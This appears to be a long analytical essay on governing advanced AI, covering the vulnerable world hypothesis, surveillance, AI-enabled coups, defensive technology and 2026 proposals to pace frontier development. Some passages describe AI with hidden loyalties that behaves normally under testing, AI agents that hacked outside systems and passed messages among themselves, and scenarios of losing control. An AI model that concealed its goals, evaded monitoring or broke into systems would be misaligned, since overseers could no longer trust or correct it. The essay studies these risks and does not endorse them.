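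His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his example, sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would have worked just as well. Governments might have closed every physics department, but some of the banned researchers would have guessed the reason and told others. In the optimistic version of the story, people destroy many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity.

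The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will eventually become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, so it includes many that people would survive.

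| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
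| 0 | People cause it by accident, after wrongly judging the technology safe | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could create more than one of these vulnerabilities. If it helped novices make pathogens, it would move the world towards type 1. Bostrom counts a race to superintelligence as type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone who takes bigger risks.

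### Why ordinary policing wouldn't be enough

He thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,200 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent, the rest would destroy 82 cities, which would be appalling but probably survivable. If each could release a pathogen that kills billions, a single attacker who got through could kill billions. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,200, the police could miss only about one attacker in 78,000.

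Making people less violent would help little. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would take one attacker or thousands to cause disaster. If the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of would-be attackers would prevent disaster only about 7.5 per cent of the time, since $\log 2/\log 10{,}000$ is 0.075. Bostrom suggests 5 to 10 per cent.

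He also rejects a complete stop to technology, which he thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate for ever. He supports stopping some particular dangerous research, but a general defence against black balls would need both extremely effective policing and a world authority able to overrule states.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send the police. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. A halt to frontier AI wouldn't necessarily prevent such a system, since weaker AI might be good enough to run it.

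If governments wait until a black ball appears, they might be too late, because they would need years to build the system and might have only days. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that somebody might then switch it on for the wrong reasons. He doesn't say that governments should build it. He regards the hypothesis as unproven, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he leaves the case against surveillance and world government largely to others. He would start with smaller steps, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials and improving air filters.

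In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he has never seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons or hacking. He also warns against designing policy around very unlikely extremes. The evidence on hacking has changed since then, but he is right that an imagined bomb is a poor guide to how much surveillance people need now.

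The physicist Michael Nielsen would replace the yes-or-no hypothesis with a question of degree. In *Which Future?* (2026), he points out that the great powers couldn't have wiped out humanity in 1900 but plausibly could by 1960, at enormous expense. Biology is now putting huge destruction within reach of smaller groups. He thinks it very likely that a superintelligence would discover cheap ways to end civilisation, and that people would find them much faster with its help.

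### A tyranny that never ends

A world authority strong enough to stop every attacker could also suppress any rebellion against it. Ord calls one possible result a "world in chains", in which a small group permanently imposes its rule on everyone else. This would meet the definition used for existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Past totalitarian regimes fell or softened because they lost wars, because new leaders believed in them less than the founders did, or because their people could see freer countries doing better. A world government would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours, and if people lived longer, it could avoid a change of leader.

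Very long tyrannies need very unusual conditions. If a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is well below one in 100 million. For an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly chance of falling has to be about 0.07 per cent. AI might make that possible by replacing the soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders.

Surveillance could easily do more harm than good. Suppose it eliminated the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord estimates at 1 in 30 over a century. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, surveillance would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than about 1 in 30. Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. That is possible, but people would have to trust whoever controlled the system for as long as it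 existed.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Someone could seize power without first setting up a world government. Today they would need many other people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the person in charge. These systems would fire on a crowd if ordered to, and they wouldn't leak the plan to a newspaper.

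Developers could also give an AI a secret loyalty. It would behave normally in tests and everyday work, then help its real master when the opportunity arose. If such systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. This would be hard to detect, given how long OpenAI took to understand the messages its agents were leaving each other.

A small group could have much better AI than anyone else. Its members could set thousands of copies to work on strategy, hacking, propaganda and new weapons, which would give them more skilled labour than a government ministry has.

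Strict central control of AI makes the last of these easier because fewer people have access to the strongest systems. But an unregulated race could also make it easier. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a company with a lead of a few months might pull far ahead, and no outsider would have the right to know what it has built or who is using it.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, independent auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. These measures would also make an AI takeover somewhat less likely. People who stage a coup with AI have to trust it with weapons and security when they can't safely let others check its work, and the AI might not be loyal to them.

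### Defences that everyone can use

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that people can reduce the danger from attackers without creating a ruler. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but he thinks AI is fundamentally different and needs unusual care. In an online poll he ran, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to having one group control it, according to BlockTempo. His followers are not a random sample, but the result shows that some technology enthusiasts fear a monopoly more than a delay.

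Buterin calls his programme d/acc. "Acc" is short for acceleration, and Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" stands for defensive, or perhaps decentralised or differential. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) explains why he wants all of these together. If people spread technology widely without improving defences, attackers thrive until somebody offers protection and takes over. If one authority provides the defences, it may become a danger itself or be wrong, and he complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. If people try to be safe by slowing technology down, whoever cheats gets ahead.

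He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already have good air filters, and a software update lets people's pocket air testers recognise the new virus within a day of its identification. Any modern hospital can make the vaccine from public instructions within weeks. The disease dies out after 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home when they are infected. The arithmetic is plausible. If filters had already cut the number of people each patient infects to two, and these precautions worked perfectly for 60 per cent of people, that number would fall to 0.8.

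Some investors have taken up the idea. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, has a programme for defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a related case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that developers can't guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than a pen maker can guarantee what people will write, so governments should regulate harmful uses. He also argued that if only licensed companies could develop powerful models, their staff and a few officials would have the full versions while everyone else had limited access, which would give the insiders enormous power.

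His worry about insiders fits the coup study well. His comparison with a pen is less convincing now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when nobody wanted them to. A law about harmful uses comes too late if the harm begins during the developer's own tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that a model asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud when the message arrives. They also argue that restrictions create single points of failure. If only a few companies may build advanced models, everyone depends on those models, and one flaw can affect all their users at once.

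People who are much more worried about AI also want better defences. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, but recommend speeding up particular uses of AI. They want AI to forecast dangers, check facts, do safety research, spot new pathogens and help rivals reach agreements. An AI weapons inspector, for instance, could examine a country's secrets and report only whether the country had kept a treaty.

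They expect that people could bring most such tools forward by only months or a few years, by collecting training data, designing tests, reserving computing power for protective research and preparing institutions to use the results. Even a short gain might be enough if the protective tool arrived before the danger. One group can start by itself, without a treaty. They think roughly 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

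In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) consider the objection that work on useful applications might speed up AI in general. They also warn that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power. Of these tools, automated safety research would probably lose the most from a halt, because it is likely to need stronger models.

### Where shared defences work

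Nielsen compares this approach to fire safety. People protect themselves with fire-resistant buildings, alarms and fire brigades, rather than trying to invent a match that can't start a dangerous fire. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, about as much as the 1 per cent of GDP that Jones would spend on the risk from AI. So rich countries can afford very expensive protection against dangers they take seriously.

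Nielsen is pessimistic about making each model safe. The developers of Evo 2, an open biological model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but he thinks others could easily undo this by training the model further. Researchers led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open language model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents for only a few hundred dollars.

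But human attackers, unlike fires, look for gaps in defences, and a hostile superintelligence would look much harder. Buterin lists hacking, a plague and persuasion as ways AI might take over, and wants a separate defence against each. If each defence had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only 73 per cent.

Shared defences work best when they limit the damage from every attack, as air filters do even when the police miss an attacker. They fail if one successful attack is enough to cause the disaster, or if the defence costs far more than the attack. They also fail if people don't use them, as the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 showed.

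Defences also have to exist before they are needed. People dealt with smog and the hole in the ozone layer after years of visible damage, but nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

### A central switch for decentralised AI

The criticism Buterin found most persuasive was that all this would take decades, while superintelligence might be a few years away. He therefore considered what rules he would accept if the danger were high and time were short.

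He prefers legal liability. People who use AI would pay for the harm it causes, and so might the companies that offer or develop it. He would even consider making organisations liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe, which would give every hospital and laboratory a reason to improve its security. Liability appeals to him because it doesn't depend on guessing which kind of model will be dangerous. A Californian bill in 2024 targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

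Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. If a company worth $100 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most 1 per cent of it, and if humanity went extinct, there would be no one left to compensate. Buterin also concedes that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a secure chip and stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. If compute quadruples every year, as in the overhang example, a 90 per cent cut would undo about 20 months of growth, and a 99 per cent cut about 40.

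This switch is surprisingly centralised for a proposal from somebody who distrusts central control. Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could shut down nearly all the world's large AI systems, including those protecting hospitals from hackers. If each had a 1 per cent chance a year of wrongly refusing to sign, a wrongful shutdown would happen about once every 34 years. Requiring only two signatures would make wrongful shutdowns about a hundred times rarer, but two bodies would then have to refuse to sign to stop a real danger.

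Buterin regards both liability and the switch as temporary measures, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today. He wants to use the time they provide to build defences. So even on his view, shared defences may not be ready without a pause.

Nielsen and Bostrom both hope that clever design can make surveillance safer. With one form of encryption, a company could check a DNA order for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of it. A monitoring system could require several independent institutions to approve each search. These methods limit what any one official can do, but they don't help much if the same people control all the institutions.

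### Would fewer companies be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of how the number of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the danger. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

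When the same total resources are divided among more companies, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

A company can rationally race to build AI even if it would be better off if nobody did. Suppose, for illustration, that the company values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a catastrophe at −10, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent whoever wins. The company then races because winning is worth −1.2 to it on average, while letting the rival win is worth −2.

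Giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. They also find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances.

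The case for spreading AI widely to prevent tyranny is weaker if each extra developer adds to the risk of an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer adds one percentage point to that risk, while the risk that somebody seizes power is 16 per cent divided by the number of developers. The total risk is 17 per cent with one developer and 11.6 per cent with ten, and it is lowest with four, at 8 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but having one developer and having dozens could both be more dangerous than having some number in between.

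Even a single project could have several independent overseers, each with full access and the power to stop it. That would avoid a race without leaving one person in charge, provided the overseers really were independent.

### Who should hold the brake?

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development. His plan included putting outside evaluators, such as METR, inside each frontier company to check whether it kept its promises. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, and he believes that Amodei is sincere. But he thinks the plan would let the industry regulate itself on terms that suit Anthropic.

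Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments require them to and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that a badly paid evaluator would soon want to join the company, while a well-paid one would probably depend on Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

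The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. METR uncovered a great deal without any legal power over OpenAI, but only within limits that OpenAI set. Outside evaluators can be useful without such power, but they can't make a company stop.

In November Amodei proposed legislation for frontier companies, which answers part of Karpf's objection. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. Howard had raised much the same worry about licensing three years earlier.

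The charge is plausible, because rules often cost small companies proportionately more. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend half. Governments could exempt small developers, but a project as cheap as DeepSeek's $6 million model might then escape rules meant for powerful AI. A rule that benefits Anthropic can still make AI safer, so Amodei's interest in it is a reason to examine the details rather than reject the rule.

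Karpf would rather have the government enforce the rules, and he cites the former regulator Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much tougher on AI companies. Unlike METR, a regulator can demand documents and impose fines. But presidents and generals could also use AI to seize power, and Buterin expects governments to exempt their armed forces from any safety rules they pass. Courts, legislators and outside inspectors would therefore need access to military AI projects as well as commercial ones, and few governments would readily agree to that.

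## The 2026 proposals to slow AI without stopping it

In 2026, Amodei and many others building frontier AI wanted to slow it down without stopping it. The idea appeals to people who hope AI will protect them from other dangers, because they would still get that protection, only later. How well it would work depends on how much time it would gain and what safety researchers could do with that time.

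### A letter from 1,171 employees

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed. The letter later had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

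The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A company that privately wants to slow down can do little about it unless it knows that its rivals want to as well. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter could only guess that companies wanted this.

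### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his September call to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

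Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to give employee-like access to the outside evaluators that Karpf criticised. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

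In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

His slowdown could delay a cure by a year, just as a one-year pause could, so the benefits of AI don't favour the slowdown. His case against a short pause therefore depends mainly on rivals, and on how much researchers would learn from the stronger models they could still build during a slowdown.

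Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A speed limit would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Finally, the government could hold back models that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer and more secure.

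The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much stronger model to help develop the next one. The rule would have the most effect when progress is fastest. If AI's contribution to research speed doubles every year, a 90-day-old model is about 84 per cent as useful as the newest one. If the contribution doubles every month, the older model is only about an eighth as useful.

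Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, will try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

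In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't easily check whether a pause is real, which is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the companies.

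### OpenAI's limits and the White House accord

OpenAI proposes limiting how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast it improves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Before each increase in capability, companies would have to show that their safeguards worked, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

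The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, solving alignment alone wouldn't justify building a superintelligence that could end most other dangers.

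Somebody would also have to measure how capable a model is. Pachocki has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

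Perplexity is a simple measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. After pretraining, developers train models to complete tasks, which can make them much better at hacking without making them any better at predicting text. Language models also already predict the next word better than people do, so perplexity can't easily show how far ahead of people a model is at anything else.

The American government has so far asked for much less. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee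 the other three. They should also make sure their models don't unintentionally hack into other systems.

The accord is voluntary and puts no limit on the pace of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team or board committee can do little if executives ignore it, and the accord gives the outside auditor no power over executives either.

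### Slower can be more dangerous

Slowing down doesn't necessarily make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. The catastrophe he models is a permanent loss of human control over AI. State risk comes from operating the current AI system, and step risk from training a stronger one.

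Let $F$ be capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and let $\dot F$ be how much it rises in a month. Without any safety research, the cumulative hazard is

$$H=\int_0^1\frac{h(F)}{\dot F}\,dF+\int_0^1 k(F)\,dF,$$

where $h$ is the state hazard per month and $k$ is the step hazard per unit of capability. Speed appears only in the first term. Developing AI at half the speed therefore doubles the state risk and leaves the step risk as it was.

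In the 75 per cent scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.386, half from each source. At half speed the hazard rises to 2.079 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5 per cent. The slower pace is safer only if the safety work done in the extra time cuts this hazard by more than a third. If that work halves the hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls to 65 per cent.

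In the full model, safety knowledge $S$ multiplies both kinds of hazard by $e^{-S}$. Knowledge gained early keeps protecting people from every later AI model. But nobody knows how fast research adds to safety knowledge, and a regulator has to write the rules before finding out.

### A ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might promise to cap the danger in any month. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, a ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. The regulator might also promise that no stage of development will arrive so late that a foreign rival takes the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises.

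Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters think that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. They think that capping the risk could lower that chance to about 40 per cent, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. These figures are the forecasters' judgements. To derive the productivity of safety research from the 40 per cent figure, Gan adds his own assumption that the cap is equivalent to a one-year pause. On that assumption, each month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

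Gan's ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. To meet it, researchers would have to make the final model about 57 times safer than it would be with no safety research, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If developers spent all their compute on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them 17.2 months. Eighteen months of development plus a year's delay gives them 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no policy can keep both promises.

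Gan also describes a policy that would keep them if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. Developers do only safety research for the first year. Their compute doubles every six months, so after that year they have four times as much. They can then follow the original schedule a year late, using an eighth of their compute for capability research instead of half, and the rest for safety. At 69 per cent of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent.

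| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| One-year pause at the start, with capability researchers' compute moved to safety | As assumed | 15% | Better models arrive a year late |
| One year of safety research only, then the original schedule with all spare compute on safety | 69% of that | 8% | No service for 30 months |

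Under the policy in the last row, customers lose all the value of AI services in the first two years, but only 13 per cent of the value over five years. The five-year loss is small because, under the model's assumptions, services improve very quickly, so most of their value comes later.

Thirty months without AI would be a serious loss for people who want it to protect them from other dangers. Vaccine researchers and cybersecurity workers would lose even the models they use today, which the 2025 draft treaty would let them keep. The one-year pause in the middle row achieves most of the reduction in risk without taking AI away from anyone, though it exceeds the monthly ceiling.

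These results favour slowing down early, when waiting adds little risk because the current model isn't very dangerous yet. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. In the basic scenario, a pause that begins after about month 16 makes catastrophe more likely, because people are exposed to a dangerous model while they wait and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

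Bostrom advised building quickly and pausing just before release, partly because researchers can learn more from a finished system. If Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and that half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves to the ninth month. Pausing then leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for pausing immediately, so pausing too early adds little risk even on those assumptions. But in Gan's scenario AI models stay in use during a pause, while Bostrom's finished system would remain unreleased, which might make a late pause much safer.

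Someone who thinks 75 per cent is far too high can still use the model. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 5 per cent, the policy in the last row lowers it to about 0.3 per cent. That reduction is far larger than the background danger that a year's delay adds.

But the ceiling would have to fall in the same proportion, to about 0.06 per cent per company per month, and nobody can estimate the danger from an AI system that precisely.

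A regulator could avoid measuring danger by controlling how companies use their compute. In one of the AI Futures Project's examples, at least 70 per cent would serve customers and 25 per cent would go to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Inspectors can check how a company uses its chips more easily than they can check a probability. But if the safety research produced little, dangerous models would still arrive on schedule. Under a ceiling, weak safety research would instead lengthen the delay, and the country might lose its lead.

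### How much time would these measures gain?

The AI Futures Project welcomes much of Amodei's plan but thinks it is far too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates of how long each measure would delay AI, taken from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
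| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay shrinks to two or three days largely because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. It also doesn't measure the delay's full value, since six weeks of better security could prevent the model's theft even if the model arrived on almost the same date.

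The bottom row is more of a problem for Amodei, because he hopes to gain a year or two and his proposed waiting period would gain less than half a year. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or from government decisions to hold models back.

Lifland and his colleagues think even two years would be too short. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks very small, but they believe this would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. They don't expect AI's help with the research to change that. The American lead is much shorter than the time they believe is needed, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary.

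They would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. They have two versions of the deal, Plan A and Plan S. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would follow Plan B and resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind, while trying to slow China down.

The disagreement is mostly about how productive safety research is, which is also the unknown in Gan's model. Gan uses the group's own judgements and finds that a year's delay could do a lot of good. But an 8 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI is not very small.

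In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that Amodei never really argues that careful work can make the risks small. He also criticises Anthropic's "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can push its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Amodei tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in them. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that a company can do it without being in the lead. Amodei accepts that the method works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

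Critics on the other side see the plan as regulatory capture. Mandatory audits fit that charge better than some of the plan's other details. A company seeking protection would probably want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. The waiting period would also burden the leading companies most, because it applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

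### The lead over China

Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown because he thinks China would catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei acknowledges the worry and says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months.

How much time can a country gain before its rival catches up? Suppose it is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $s$ of its normal speed, while the rival moves at a fraction $v$ of that same normal speed. If $v$ is larger than $s$, the rival draws level after $L/(v-s)$ months, and by then the leader has gained

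$$\frac{(1-s)L}{v-s}$$

months compared with going at full speed. If the rival is as fast as the leader normally is, $v$ is 1 and the answer is simply $L$. A six-month lead then buys six months, whether the leader stops completely or only slows down.

If something holds the rival to three-quarters of that speed, stopping gains eight months and going at half speed gains twelve. A leader that slowed only to three-quarters speed would never lose its lead. This is an advantage of pacing over a halt, and it explains why Amodei wants America to keep its export controls while it slows down. He supports three bills to tighten restrictions on chips.

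A leader that stops may also have more time than its lead suggests, if the AI Futures Project is right that rivals would take a year to catch up. Presumably rivals find copying the leader easier than making the same advances on their own.

But the measures that hold China back may also make it less willing to cooperate. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and help nobody.

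Unsurprisingly, China distrusts a slowdown whose supporters also want to preserve America's lead. If Amodei is right that a year or two is enough, America might manage without China's agreement, provided export controls work well. But export controls can't gain enough time if many years are needed, as the AI Futures Project says.

John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. He compared it to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals eventually had to start talking about limits. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help either government warn the other about an AI that had escaped control, but it wouldn't show whether the other was keeping to a limit on development.
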